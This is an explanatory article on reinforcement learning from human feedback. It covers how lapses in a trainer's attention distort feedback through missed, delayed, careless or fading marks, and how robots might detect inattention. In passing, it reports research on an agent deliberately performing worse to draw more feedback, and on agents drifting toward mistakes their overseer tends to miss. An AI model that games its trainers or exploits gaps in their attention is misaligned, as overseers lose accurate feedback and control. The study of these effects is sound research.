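# Learning from human feedback when the trainer is not paying attention

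## How machines learn from a person's judgements, and why they assume the person is watching

Learning from human feedback is a way of training robots and software in which a person judges what the system does and the system changes its behaviour in response. The person might press a "good" or "bad" button while a robot works, or choose the better of two answers from a chatbot. This requires fairly little skill, because someone who could not program a robot, or do its task by hand, can often still tell whether it did well. But the person has to watch what the system does in order to judge it, and people sometimes look away.

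*Active Attention-Modified Policy Shaping* (Kessler Faulkner, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a person teaching a robot to put away cups and plates by marking its moves as good or bad. The robot gets feedback while it puts away four cups in a row. Then the person turns away to wash dishes, and the robot tries to put away a plate for the first time. It gets no feedback on this attempt, although feedback on a first plate would probably have taught it more than feedback on a fifth cup.

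### States, rewards and Q-values

The robot is an agent, a system that acts and learns from the results. At each step, the agent picks an action from a list based on its state, which is the set of facts about its surroundings that matter for that choice (where each cup is, what the gripper holds). Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. In reinforcement learning, the designer writes a reward function, which returns a number after every action, and the agent searches for the policy that yields the most reward over time.

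Kessler Faulkner and colleagues tested their method on a small task of this kind. A robot had to sort four cups into two boxes by colour and then declare the job finished. It lost 1 point each time it placed or removed a cup, earned 100 for a correct finish, and lost 10 for a mistaken one. The best possible score was 96, because the robot had to place four cups before earning the 100.

Nearly all of that reward comes at the end, so the agent needs a way to learn that the first placement was worth making. Q-learning does this with a table of Q-values. The entry Q(s, a) estimates the total reward the agent will collect if it takes action a in state s and acts well from then on. With all four cups in the right boxes, declaring the job finished is worth 100. With one cup left, placing it correctly is worth 99, and so on back to 96 for the first cup. (Many designers also discount future reward,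 so that a distant 100 counts for less than an immediate one.) The agent starts without these figures and learns them by trial. After each action, it moves its estimate for that action part of the way towards the sum of the reward it just received and the best Q-value in the new state. Over many attempts, the estimates for earlier actions come to reflect the 100 at the end.

An agent that always took the action with the highest current Q-value might never find out that it had underrated another one. A common remedy is Boltzmann exploration, in which the agent chooses at random but favours high Q-values:

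Pr_q(a) = e^(Q(s,a)/τ) / (the sum of e^(Q(s,a′)/τ) over all available actions a′)

The constant τ, called the temperature, sets how strongly the robot favours actions with higher Q-values. Suppose that early in training the robot is holding a plate, with a Q-value of 1.0 for the upper shelf and 0.5 for the lower rack. At a temperature of 0.5 it chooses the shelf 73% of the time, while at a temperature of 5 it chooses almost at random.

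An agent can do all of this without a person, but it learns slowly, and trial and error can do damage outside a simulator. In *Policy Shaping with Supervisory Attention Driven Exploration*, Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz (2018) imagine a robot that already handles cups well but keeps trying out more efficient motions while it is alone in the house. It would probably break a lot of glass. A person who judges each action just after it happens can speed up the learning and can step in. It is less obvious how the agent should use those judgements.

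### Predicting the trainer's feedback

One approach is to drop the reward function and learn from the person alone. Knox and Stone (2008) built an agent that does this in *TAMER*. A trainer (some papers say "teacher") watches the agent act and afterwards judges how good the behaviour was. This judgement is called evaluative feedback, as distinct from a demonstration or an instruction. The agent learns to predict the feedback and takes the action with the highest prediction.

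Their test case was the computer game Tetris, in which falling blocks have to fill complete rows. For each legal placement, the agent works out how the board would change, describes the change as a list of numerical features, multiplies each feature by a weight, and adds the results. The total is the feedback it predicts for that placement. When the trainer responds, the agent compares the response with the prediction and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. It does not add up future feedback, because Knox and Stone assume that the trainer's response already takes a move's later effects into account. For example, a trainer who can see that a block will leave an awkward gap marks the move down at once.

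This works well when people watch and give feedback. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009), nine people trained Tetris agents, which cleared about 66 lines per game by the third game. The self-taught programs used for comparison cleared five or fewer by then, but the best of them cleared hundreds of thousands after thousands of games.

This design depends heavily on the trainer's attention, as Knox and Stone acknowledge. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the hard part is credit assignment, or working out which of many earlier actions earned a late reward. They write that this problem is "no longer present with an attentive human trainer", since such a trainer responds within a moment of the behaviour. In their other test, a simulated car that must rock its way out of a valley, the agent acted about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for anyone to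 judge single actions. So they spread each judgement over the agent's actions between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds before it. That window makes sense if the trainer pressed the button in reaction to what was just on the screen. If the trainer glanced up late, or was reacting to something from several seconds ago, the credit goes to the wrong actions.

Exploration depends on the trainer too. A TAMER agent always takes the action with the highest predicted feedback. Knox and Stone found that it still explored enough, because a good trainer keeps giving a bad action negative feedback until the agent predicts better feedback for another one. Without the trainer, the agent keeps acting on the predictions it has already learned. Knox and Stone designed the agent not to update its weights when it receives no feedback, since the trainer may have stopped paying attention or may have quit, satisfied with the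 result. They made no similar provision for feedback from a trainer who had not been watching.

### Feedback as evidence that an action is right

Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013) object in *Policy Shaping* to turning feedback into reward, because there is no principled way to decide how many points "yes, that's right" is worth, and the right figure changes with the task. When they added feedback to the ordinary reward for comparison, 100 points per piece of feedback worked best in one simple video game and 1 point in another. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) add in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* that if a person's feedback is to serve as an estimate of long-run reward, the person would have to keep track of the whole sequence of future rewards, which seems difficult for someone giving feedback with two buttons.

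Policy shaping avoids the conversion. It treats a mark as evidence about whether the action was right, and the strength of the evidence depends on how far the designer trusts the trainer. The trust parameter C is the assumed probability that one piece of feedback is correct. The net feedback, written Delta, is the number of positive marks minus the number of negative marks that an action has received in a given state. The probability that the action is a good one is then

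Pr_c(a) = C^Delta / (C^Delta + (1 − C)^Delta)

The formula is Bayes' rule with even starting odds. If the action is good, a positive mark has probability C and a negative mark has probability 1 − C; if it is bad, these probabilities swap. One positive and one negative mark therefore cancel out, and each surplus positive mark multiplies the odds that the action is good by C/(1 − C). With C = 0.9 that factor is 9, so an action with net feedback of 2 has odds of 81 to 1 in its favour, a probability of 0.988. With C = 0.7, the value that Cederborg and colleagues used for their human trainers, the same net feedback gives a probability of only 0.84. With C = 0.5 the marks are random, so the probability stays at 0.5 however many there are.

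To choose an action, the agent multiplies this probability by the one it derived from its Q-values, does the same for every other action, and divides by the total so that the results sum to 1:

Pr(a) = Pr_q(a) × Pr_c(a) / (the sum of the same product over all available actions)

In the earlier example of the robot with the plate, the Q-values gave the upper shelf 73% and the lower rack 27%. If the trainer has marked the rack as good twice and has never marked the shelf, the shelf stays at 0.5. The products are then 0.366 for the shelf and 0.266 for the rack, and dividing each by their sum raises the rack's share from 27% to 42%. If the trainer also marks the shelf as bad once, the shelf's 0.5 drops to 0.1 and the rack's share rises to 78%. Praise can at most double an action's weight relative to an unmarked one (from 0.5 towards 1), while blame can reduce it almost to zero.

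Griffith and colleagues used a stricter version in which each state has only one right action, so praise for one action counts against all the others. They took the reward-based probabilities from a different form of Q-learning. Cederborg and colleagues used the simpler formula above with Boltzmann exploration.

Attention enters the formula mostly through C, the probability that a mark is correct. Griffith and colleagues assume that the person giving feedback knows the right answer, and that mistakes come from noise between what the person means and what the agent receives. A single value of C covers the whole session. If a trainer is right nine times in ten while watching, and no better than chance while reading a phone, C stays at 0.9 throughout, and two idle presses of the "good" button produce the same 0.988 as two considered ones. The formula also treats every mark as independent evidence.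 Cederborg and colleagues concede that this is an approximation, because a person who has misjudged an action once may well misjudge it again. Lapses, meaning periods when the person is not attending to what they are supposed to judge, make the approximation less accurate, since a distracted trainer is likely to make several bad marks close together.

Griffith and colleagues did allow for missing feedback. Their simulated trainer responded to each action with a fixed probability, which they set as low as one in ten. This is a reasonable model of someone who watches and only sometimes responds, but not of someone who spends ten minutes at the sink and misses every action in that time, including any the robot tries for the first time.

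### Preference labels and reward models

Language models learn from a slightly different kind of judgement. An annotator, usually paid, reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one, which produces a preference label. Developers train a reward model on many of these labels to predict how people would score a new answer, then use reinforcement learning to push the language model towards answers with high predicted scores. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes this as the basic recipe and notes that it is now one part of a longer training process. Developers still collect such labels. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 lists "preference selection" among the jobs that crowd workers do for the company. Annotators judge recorded text, so taking a break does no harm, but there is a risk that they will label answers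 they have not read.

### Absence, abstention and careless responses

Suppose the robot in the kitchen puts a plate on the lower rack and receives no mark. The trainer may have been absent, which here means not paying attention. Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz define attention as watching the robot and staying aware of its actions, so a person two metres away with their back turned is as absent as one who has left the house. The robot can't infer their opinion of where it put the plate from their silence, because they never saw it.

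Silence can also mean abstention, where the trainer saw everything and chose not to respond. Abstention can carry a good deal of information, since some trainers stay silent when they are content and respond only to mistakes, while others do the reverse. *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (Loftin et al., 2014) reports that an agent that interprets this silence correctly can learn significantly faster. Abstention is also common. In a study by Cederborg and colleagues, 26 people judging a recorded Pac-Man game stayed silent on 30% of moves on average.

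Now suppose the trainer, still at the sink, hears the clink of china and calls out "good" without turning round. This mark is a careless response, and if it is unrelated to what the robot did, its true C is 0.5. An annotator who clicks the left-hand answer every time to get through a batch is doing the same thing.

In a plain log of marks, absence and abstention both appear as an empty entry, and a careless "good" looks the same as a considered one. To tell them apart, the agent needs more evidence, such as a camera on the trainer's face or a pattern across many responses. The distinction matters because the agent should learn nothing about the plate from an absent trainer, may learn something from an abstaining one, and should disregard a careless "good". Kessler Faulkner and colleagues observe that the earlier methods they reviewed for reinforcement learning with human feedback treat a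 missing response the same way whether the trainer is away or is watching and choosing not to respond.

Researchers have known for some time that trainers can't be expected to pay constant attention. *Learning Shaping Strategies in Human-in-the-loop Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes doing so as mentally taxing for human teachers and sometimes "simply unrealistic". Attention-modified policy shaping, which Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz introduced the same year, makes the robot's choice of actions depend on whether anyone is watching. But such work has remained somewhat peripheral to the field. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) surveys learning from evaluative feedback and presents TAMER, policy shaping and related approaches as the main methods. It mentions trainers who may not be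 paying attention in half a sentence, with a single citation, under "Extensions and Outlook".

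## How lapses of attention corrupt feedback

A trainer who looks away may miss an action, respond to it late, or press a button without having seen anything. Over a longer stretch, the trainer may stop responding altogether. Each lapse misleads a learning agent differently, and only some of the errors average out as feedback accumulates.

### Missing feedback counted as zero

Suppose a robot can put plates on a shelf or in a rack. The trainer thinks a plate on the shelf deserves +1 and a plate in the rack deserves +0.6. But the shelf is behind the trainer, who sees only half the placements there and all the placements in the rack. If the robot records a zero whenever it receives no feedback, it will average 0.5 for the shelf and 0.6 for the rack, so it will learn to prefer the worse action.

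If the trainer missed half of everything, the averages would be 0.5 and 0.3, so the zeros would not change the ranking. The ranking can change when attention depends on what the agent is doing. In this example, the shelf's average falls below the alternative's once the trainer misses more than 40% of the placements there. Missed mistakes also make bad behaviour score better than it should. A mistake that deserves −1, but which the trainer sees one time in ten, averages −0.1. That is better than the score for a small fault that deserves −0.3 and that the trainer always notices, so the agent drifts towards the mistakes its trainer tends to miss.

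Designers can treat silence as zero feedback without meaning to. A simple way to use feedback is to add it to the ordinary reward, which adds zero on any step without feedback. TAMER avoids the problem by skipping the update when the trainer is silent. The shelf then keeps its average of 1, but the agent learns about it half as fast.

Rare feedback can also do harm when the gaps are random. Griffith and colleagues gave simulated agents in a small version of Pac-Man correct feedback on one action in ten. They compared policy shaping with three methods that convert feedback into numerical values. All three did worse than an agent with no feedback, while policy shaping did about as well as that agent. The three methods reduce the influence of an action's feedback at every step that brings no new feedback on that action, so the influence depends on how recent the feedback is as well as on how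 much evidence it contains. When feedback was infrequent or inconsistent, agents whose feedback went directly into the reward could also get stuck in loops, with Pac-Man moving back and forth between two squares until the ghost came near.

### Late feedback credited to the wrong action

When TAMER spreads a mark over several recent actions, it sets each action's share using a probability distribution that Knox and Stone assumed for the trainer's delay. An action's credit is the probability that the mark was meant for it, which is the area under the distribution between the action's start and end, counting back from the mark. The credits add up to 1. Delays under 0.2 seconds get no probability, since people can't react that fast.

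For the simulated car, which acted about every 0.15 seconds, they treated every delay from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds as equally likely. If a mark arrives just as an action ends, that action gets no credit, the one before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each. The agent then blends the features of those actions in the same proportions and updates its weights as if the mark were for the blend.

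If a trainer who is half-watching responds after three seconds, the car has acted about twenty times since the action the trainer had in mind. That action gets no credit, and the whole mark goes to whatever the car was doing 0.2 to 0.6 seconds before the response. If the car has changed direction in the meantime, praise meant for pushing left is credited to pushing right. Because the credits always add up to 1, the agent learns as much from this late mark as from a prompt one.

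A wider window would catch more late marks, but it would spread the credit from each mark over more actions. In *Deep TAMER*, which extends TAMER to agents that learn from screen images, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) assumed that all delays between 0.2 and 4 seconds were equally likely. At the car's pace, this window would cover about 25 actions, each with about 4% of the credit. The action from three seconds ago would get 4%, but so would each of the others, and the share for an action that the trainer marked promptly would drop from 37.5% to 4%. If a mark came five seconds late, the intended action would still get no credit.

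An agent can still learn despite this blurring. Fifteen minutes of feedback were enough to train an agent to play the video game *Bowling* better than people did, often including its own trainers. When the neighbouring actions vary from one piece of feedback to the next, the credit they wrongly receive tends to cancel out, and the action the trainer meant to judge stands out. But the agent has little basis for telling two actions apart if one nearly always follows the other.

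Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018) tested delayed feedback in *DQN-TAMER*, and they name the trainer's concentration as one factor that affects the delay. Their simulated trainer marked each move in a maze as good if it brought the agent closer to the goal and bad otherwise. The mark arrived immediately 30% of the time, one step late 60% and two steps late 10%. They found that this feedback could harm learning if the agent treated it as immediate.

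Early in training, an agent often alternates between stepping towards the goal and stepping away from it. A mark that arrives one step late then applies to the opposite kind of move, while a mark that arrives two steps late applies, by luck, to the same kind of move as the one the trainer judged. In a small calculation based on this pattern, 60% of the marks have the wrong sign, although the trainer made no mistakes.

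Their own method still worked when its assumptions about delay were somewhat wrong. It assumed a delay of zero, one or two steps, each equally likely. However, the true delays all fell within that range, and a real lapse can easily delay a mark beyond it. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021), a survey, also questions whether feedback computed from distance to the goal represents human feedback, which leans positive and changes over time.

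Even attentive trainers sometimes use feedback to suggest what the learner should do next. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, by Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 18 people taught a simulated robot to bake a cake by sending it positive or negative messages, which they could attach to particular objects. The instructions described these messages as feedback, but 15 of the 18 rewarded the bowl or the tray while it stood empty on the shelf, apparently to suggest that the robot should pick it up next. A learner that credits messages only to a window of past actions cannot interpret such a message correctly.

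### Careless presses

An inattentive trainer may go on pressing buttons. Let a be the share of marks that the trainer makes while watching, and c the probability that such a mark is correct. If the other marks are random, half of them will be right by chance, and the overall accuracy is

a × c + (1 − a)/2

With a = 0.8 and c = 0.95, this gives 0.76 + 0.10 = 0.86. A designer who knew these figures would naturally set policy shaping's trust parameter C to 0.86.

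That value is right if each press has an independent one-in-five chance of being careless. But lapses probably come in spells, like the trainer's ten minutes at the sink. Suppose that during such a spell the robot makes the same placement three times and the trainer calls out "good" each time without looking. With C = 0.86, each mark multiplies the odds that the placement is good by 0.86/0.14, or about 6.1. Three marks bring the odds to 232 to 1, so the agent is 99.6% confident that the placement is good.

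The agent may have no way of knowing that the trainer was away, but it could allow for the possibility. Assume that spells are long, so that the trainer was either watching for all three presses or for none of them. A good placement then gets three "good" marks with probability

0.8 × 0.95³ + 0.2 × 0.5³ = 0.711

and a bad placement gets them with probability

0.8 × 0.05³ + 0.2 × 0.5³ = 0.025

The odds that the placement is good are 28 to 1, or 96.6%, so the chance that it is bad is about eight times what policy shaping calculates. The error arises because policy shaping assumes that the three marks are independent. No single value of C fixes this, because a value that suits three marks from one spell is too low for three marks from different days.

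Careless presses may not be random either. Thomaz and colleagues found that 69.8% of their participants' rewards were positive, and most people already leaned that way in the first quarter of training, well before the robot was behaving correctly. These people were presumably watching, but the finding suggests that an idle press is more likely to be "good" than "bad". If every careless press is "good", the probability of three "good" presses in a row is 0.886 for a good placement and 0.200 for a bad one. The odds that the placement is good fall to 4.4 to 1, a confidence of 82%. A single "good" already gives odds of 4 to 1, so the second and third presses add almost nothing. If half of the robot's placements are good, the trainer's average accuracy is still 0.86, and a designer who measured only the average would not notice the difference.

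Careless praise is fairly easy to correct, because the robot repeats the action and the trainer, back from the sink, sees it and presses "bad". The effects of careless blame tend to last longer. Three idle presses of "bad" cut the placement's probability to 0.4%, so the robot hardly ever tries it again and the trainer gets few chances to correct the mistake. Cancelling those presses also takes three considered presses of "good".

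Griffith and colleagues tested what happens when the designer gets C, the assumed probability that feedback is right, wrong. Their simulated trainer was right 80% of the time and responded to half of the actions. An agent that assumed 55% gained almost nothing from the feedback, while an agent that assumed 100% learned faster than one that used the true figure. They recommend a value slightly above the true one, but warn that too much trust can lead to a poor policy, especially when feedback is very rare. This advice is risky when the trainer's attention lapses, because the simulated errors were independent, and a higher C makes the agent's false confidence worse when errors come in runs. Griffith and colleagues accept that a fixed C may not be enough for real people, and leave estimating it during training to future work.

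### Feedback that dries up

The best-known evidence that people give less feedback over time comes from Cobot, a software agent that Isbell and colleagues ran in LambdaMOO, a text-based online world where people chat. Every few minutes Cobot chose one of nine actions, such as raising a topic, introducing two users to each other, starting a word game called a roll call, or staying silent. Anyone present could reward or punish it with a typed command. Friendly or hostile gestures that users already made towards each other, such as a hug or a spank, counted as weaker feedback.

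In *Cobot*, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues report on five months in 2000 when users trained an agent, also called Cobot, with rewards and punishments. Cobot took 63,123 actions, and 3,171 of them, about 5%, drew any feedback. The feedback came from 254 users, and 218 of them responded 20 times or fewer. The average reward per action fell as training went on, which would normally mean that the agent was getting worse. But the total amount of feedback also fell, counting rewards and punishments alike, so users were responding less rather than complaining more.

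Isbell and colleagues offer two explanations: users got bored with actions they had enjoyed at first, and satisfied users saw no reason to keep rewarding behaviour that was already right. Their evidence for satisfaction comes from two of the most active trainers. Cobot learned to choose roll calls 99% of the time for User M and social commentary 38% of the time for User S; choosing at random would give each action 11%. These policies matched what the two users had rewarded, yet both gave less feedback as the experiment went on. This makes satisfaction plausible, but they may also have stopped watching.

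Cobot learned these preferences despite the decline, but another agent might not. Suppose an action deserves +1, and the trainer rewards half of the early attempts but, being content with the action, only one in twenty of the later ones. If the agent counts silence as zero and gives more weight to recent experience, its estimate of the action's value will fall from 0.5 towards 0.05. Once the estimate drops below 0.2, the agent will abandon the action for an alternative that it last tried early on and scored at 0.2.

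Griffith and colleagues write that researchers have added a "drift parameter" to account for people's tendency to give less feedback over time, and they cite the Cobot work for it. But neither *Cobot* nor the longer account by Isbell and colleagues, *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2000), contains such a parameter. In both papers, Isbell and colleagues list drift among the difficulties for which they say they have no simple answers.

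If the designer assumes that the chance of a mark has fallen from 50% to 5%, the agent can divide its recent average of 0.05 by the new chance, also 0.05, and recover the original value of 1. This works only if the assumed decline is about right and applies equally to every action. The correction would give wrong values if, for example, the trainer had stopped praising cups but still praised plates.

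Feedback doesn't always decline, either. Thomaz and colleagues expected their participants to lose interest, but the number of rewards per action rose over the first three quarters of training, and for some people it passed one. In interviews, participants said they gave more feedback because they had come to see that it was helping. A parameter that assumed a decline would have made things worse here. Much of the contrast is probably due to the very different settings. Thomaz and colleagues paid people between $5 and $10, depending on how well the robot learned, for a session with an obvious goal, while Cobot's users were volunteers in a chat room over several months.

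Once feedback stops, an agent's behavior depends on what else it can learn from. Most of Knox and Stone's Tetris trainers stopped responding by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent further. Since TAMER doesn't treat silence as feedback, the agents kept the policies they had. This is a good outcome unless the trainer wandered off halfway. (Knox and Stone later tested whether an agent could get more feedback by deliberately acting worse.) Arakawa and colleagues simulated a trainer who leaves before the agent has finished learning. Their agent adds a prediction of the trainer's feedback to an estimate of long-run reward, and steadily reduces the weight on the feedback until only the reward counts. It still performed well after the trainer left, while earlier methods did worse. But this approach needs a reward function, and many people use human feedback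 to avoid writing one.

Trainers can also give less reward without stopping their feedback. Ramesh, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Yesterday's Reward is Today's Punishment*, recruited 900 people online to rate recordings of agents playing Atari games. People who had just watched an expert agent rated a middling one lower than a control group did, and people who had just watched a beginner rated it higher. These participants were attentive, so this problem is separate from lapses, but it affects an improving agent similarly because the same good move gets less reward than before.

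Ramesh and colleagues then simulated trainers whose rewards shrank as the agent's best score rose. Performance fell by up to 98%. In *Breakout*, the average score fell from 24.2 to 0.3 when the rewards shrank exponentially with every new high score. When the simulated trainer instead made a single linear cut halfway through training, agents in all four games did at least as well as those with undiminished rewards. The harm therefore depends largely on how steeply and how often rewards fall.

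### What more feedback can repair

Independent errors are the easiest to deal with. Griffith and colleagues point out that enough feedback will eventually identify the best action, as long as the trainer sometimes responds and their accuracy, C, is not exactly 0.5. A less accurate trainer has to give more feedback. At an accuracy of 0.86, it takes about three marks on a good action to make the agent 95% confident that the action is good, and at 0.55 it takes about 150. In their simulations, policy shaping agents with a trainer who was wrong 45% of the time still outperformed agents without feedback in both games tested.

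When errors come in runs, more feedback averages them out more slowly. Suppose the trainer who watches 80% of the time and presses at random otherwise gives 300 marks in 30 spells of ten, and is either watching or not for the whole of each spell. The share of correct marks then varies by chance as much as it would with only 88 independent marks. More feedback still helps, but it has to come from new spells, because extra presses from a spell when the trainer isn't watching add nothing.

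Biased errors don't average out. If the trainer sees half of the shelf placements and the agent scores the rest as zero, a thousand more plates will only bring the averages closer to 0.5 and 0.6, and the agent will become more confident in the wrong answer. In the maze, when late marks are wrong 60% of the time, the dithering agent's net feedback on a good move becomes more negative with every batch. More training doesn't fix fading feedback either, because later attempts get the fewest marks.

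The effect of careless presses depends on whether they are random or biased. If they are random, a bad action will still collect more "bad" marks than "good" ones in the long run, however rarely the trainer watches. If they are always "good", this holds only if the trainer watches often enough. A trainer who is 95% accurate while watching must watch more than about 53% of the time. Below that, a bad action gets more "good" marks than "bad" ones, and further feedback makes the agent more confident that the action is good. Preference labels for language models have the same weakness when careless annotators share a bias, for instance if they always choose the left-hand answer and one model's answers mostly appear on the left.

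## Detecting that the trainer has stopped watching

A robot has to infer a trainer's attention from where the trainer stands, which way they face, where they look and how often they respond, because no sensor measures attention directly.

Before an action, an estimate of whether the trainer is watching helps the robot decide whether to try something new. Afterwards, it helps the robot interpret a mark or a silence. A detector can be good enough for one purpose and poor for the other.

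### Where the trainer is standing

Kessler Faulkner and colleagues used a very simple detector in their cup-sorting study. Participants wore a red jacket, and the robot classified them as watching whenever an overhead camera detected a red object inside a rectangle in front of the robot's table.

The robot checked for an audience only before each action, because its method for choosing actions needs that information then. Each action took slightly over a minute, so someone who arrived ten seconds into one could watch nearly all of it and still count as absent, while someone who left after ten seconds would count as present throughout. The check is therefore better suited to choosing an action than to interpreting what the trainer did afterwards.

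Kessler Faulkner and colleagues give no accuracy figure for the detector. It probably located people well, since a camera can find a red jacket fairly easily, but location is only a rough guide to attention. Participants also had to copy lists of words at a second workstation that faced away from the robot, but from there they could still glance over and hear the cups landing on the table. And someone standing in the rectangle could have been reading a phone.

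In one of the three versions of the task, participants also pressed a button after each action they watched to tell the robot whether they would stay for the next one or leave. This gives the robot advance notice, which a camera can't. But it only covers deliberate departures, because a trainer whose mind wanders will not press "leave" first.

### Which way the trainer is facing

Posture is a slightly finer signal. One robot bartender used a rule to detect which customers wanted to be served. The customer's head had to be within 30 cm of the bar, and their torso within 10 degrees of facing straight ahead. The developers based the rule on observations of people in real bars, and compared it with several programs that learned from 5,090 labelled video frames. These programs used the positions of the head and hands, the angle of the torso, and whether the person was speaking.

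The best program gives each frame the label of the most similar frame it has already seen. On held-out frames from the same recordings, it was right 95% of the time and the rule 66%. On six new videos, the program's accuracy fell to 35%, while the rule scored 68%. Always answering "doesn't want to be served" would have scored 65%, so the rule was only slightly better than that and the program was much worse. The program probably did so well at first because successive frames of a video are nearly identical, so most of the test frames had a near-copy among the training frames.

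The second test had only 361 frames and two people, and wanting a drink is different from watching a robot work. But the drop from 95% to 35% is a good reason to ignore an attention detector's accuracy figure unless it was measured on new recordings, preferably of new people.

The detectors also switched their answers too often. Customers switched between wanting and not wanting service twice per video on average, but the 95% program switched its answer 9.3 times and the rule 4.7 times. A robot that acted on every switch would keep starting risky actions and abandoning them. Another program, which labelled each video as a sequence rather than frame by frame, switched only once per video, and its accuracy was 62%.

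### Gaze and conversation

People working together keep checking that the other person is still paying attention, and a robot can monitor these checks. Rich, Ponsler and colleagues built a program to detect four kinds of event, described in *Recognizing Engagement in Human-Robot Interaction*: one party looks or points at an object and the other looks at it too; the two look at each other's faces; one speaks and the other answers; or one nods while the other is talking.

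For the first three kinds, the program starts a timer when one party acts, then records a success if the other responds in time and a failure if not. Rich and colleagues set the limits by trial, at 3.0 seconds for looking at an object, 1.8 for returning a look and 3.1 for answering. With shorter limits, the robot moved on before people had time to react. The program also tracks the average time between events, and compares the last few moments with the whole interaction. Longer gaps, slower responses or more failures suggest that the person is losing interest.

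The design came from videos of people teaching each other to make canapés. In about nine minutes of video, a new event began every 5.7 seconds on average, but one gap lasted 70 seconds, and 13 of 24 attempts at eye contact failed. Rich and colleagues do not believe engagement was seriously breaking down at any point. The person who failed to respond was busy with a fiddly task on the table.

The method could mistake an attentive trainer for an absent one, because someone carefully watching a robot stack plates has no reason to look at its face or answer it. It seems better suited to robots that talk with their trainers. Rich and colleagues tried it on three students in a simple pointing game and do not report how often it recognised disengagement correctly.

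Other detectors rely on gaze alone. *Virtual Agent Tutors in Sheltered Workshops* (2025) describes an on-screen tutor that trains attention in people with intellectual disabilities. The system uses OpenFace to estimate the direction of the person's gaze from video. If the gaze strays more than 0.22 radians (about 13 degrees) to either side or upwards for more than 30 milliseconds, the system counts the person as inattentive and the tutor speaks up. Thirty milliseconds is about one frame of video at 30 frames per second, so a very brief glance is enough. Looking down doesn't count, because participants need to look at the keyboard. A trainer who gives feedback with keys would need the same exception, but the detector would then miss a trainer looking at a phone in their lap.

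*Automated Visual Attention Detection using Mobile Eye Tracking in Behavioral Classroom Studies* (2025) combines eye tracking with face recognition to work out which student a teacher is looking at, since gaze direction alone doesn't show this. It reports accurate results as long as the students' faces are in view and not completely hidden. A robot could use the same method to tell whether its trainer was looking at its gripper or at someone behind it, but it would have to recognise grippers and plates instead of faces, and the trainer would have to wear an eye tracker.

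Even a perfect gaze tracker would miss some lapses. *Attune* (2026) presents a tool that lets people who monitor robots on video replay and annotate their own gaze. Some of them discovered an unconscious habit of disengaging when a scene became predictable. When they couldn't tell what a robot was trying to do, their gaze became passive. A tracker might then record that the person was looking at the robot, even though they were no longer following what it did. Both findings suggest that lapses depend on the robot's behaviour. When they do, missing feedback can make a worse action look better, as in the example of the shelf and the rack.

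### When looking away is a reaction

People sometimes look away because of what they have just seen. In *Exploring Implicit Human Responses to Robot Mistakes*, Hayes, Moosaei and Riek (2016) asked 11 people to teach the Hokey Pokey to a small humanoid robot. The robot repeated the moves for each arm and leg, and the researchers had programmed it to make one obvious mistake, either by adding three extra moves or by stopping early. Two coders counted the participants' gestures on video. People glanced away 0.42 times per limb when the robot made a mistake and 0.24 times when it performed the moves correctly.

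Suppose a trainer glances away at most once per attempt, and the robot discards the feedback on every attempt where this happens. At these rates, the robot would discard the feedback on 42% of its mistakes but only 24% of its correct attempts. It would be slower to learn what not to do, because its detector would misclassify signs of disapproval as inattention.

The difference in glances is only suggestive, as Hayes and colleagues chose not to run significance tests with so few participants. They also counted glances per limb rather than per second, so a mistake that added three moves gave people more time to look away. Participants varied a lot. One looked away for an entire correct sequence after an earlier mistake, and two others picked something up and looked at that instead, which the researchers suspect was boredom or frustration. Another watched more closely when the robot retried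 a limb it had got wrong.

Other gestures might help separate the two cases. Participants frowned 0.53 times per incorrect limb and 0.21 times per correct one, and shook their heads almost only at mistakes (0.21 times against 0.01). A glance away with a shake of the head is therefore more likely to be a reaction than a glance alone is. But three of the 11 participants showed hardly any expression, even when they noticed a mistake.

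Some researchers would use the same signals as feedback. *Are You Still With Me?* proposes a continuous measure of engagement from the robot's point of view, and suggests that the robot could treat high, sustained engagement as a reward. A trainer who turned to the sink would then lower the reward for whatever the robot was doing, even if they had turned away for an unrelated reason.

In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network to estimate reward from people's faces. Their participants sat in an isolated room and watched a simulated taxi whose earnings determined their pay, so they had good reason to keep watching. Cui and colleagues point out that people in ordinary settings are often busy with their own tasks, and that a system would then also have to infer whether a reaction is related to the agent.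 A trainer might be smiling at a message on their phone, so a robot that learns from faces needs to detect attention at least as much as one that learns from buttons.

### Inferring attention from silence

Even without a camera, a robot can get some evidence of whether the trainer is watching from the pattern of responses. Ignoring careless presses for now, a trainer who isn't watching never responds, while one who is watching responds some of the time. Each action that gets no response is therefore evidence that the trainer has stopped watching.

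Suppose the trainer is watching with probability 0.8 and, when watching, stays silent on 30% of actions, the average in the Pac-Man study by Cederborg and colleagues. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the trainer is watching after n silent actions in a row is

0.8 × 0.3^n / (0.8 × 0.3^n + 0.2)

The odds start at 4 to 1 that the trainer is paying attention, and each silent action multiplies them by 0.3. The probability of attention is therefore 0.55 after one silent action, 0.26 after two and 0.10 after three.

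The calculation is valid only if the robot uses the correct rate of silence for this trainer and that rate stays constant. The rate probably changes, because trainers often respond less as training goes on. Cobot's users did, and Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues note the same tendency in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020). If an attentive trainer has come to stay silent on 90% of actions, three silences only lower the probability of attention from 0.8 to 0.74, and it takes about 34 to lower it to 0.10. A robot that still assumed 30% would mistake a satisfied trainer's silence for inattention.

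It also assumes that an attentive trainer's silences are independent of each other and of what the robot is doing. A trainer who comments only on mistakes will be silent through a long run of good actions, and the robot will wrongly conclude that the trainer has stopped watching.

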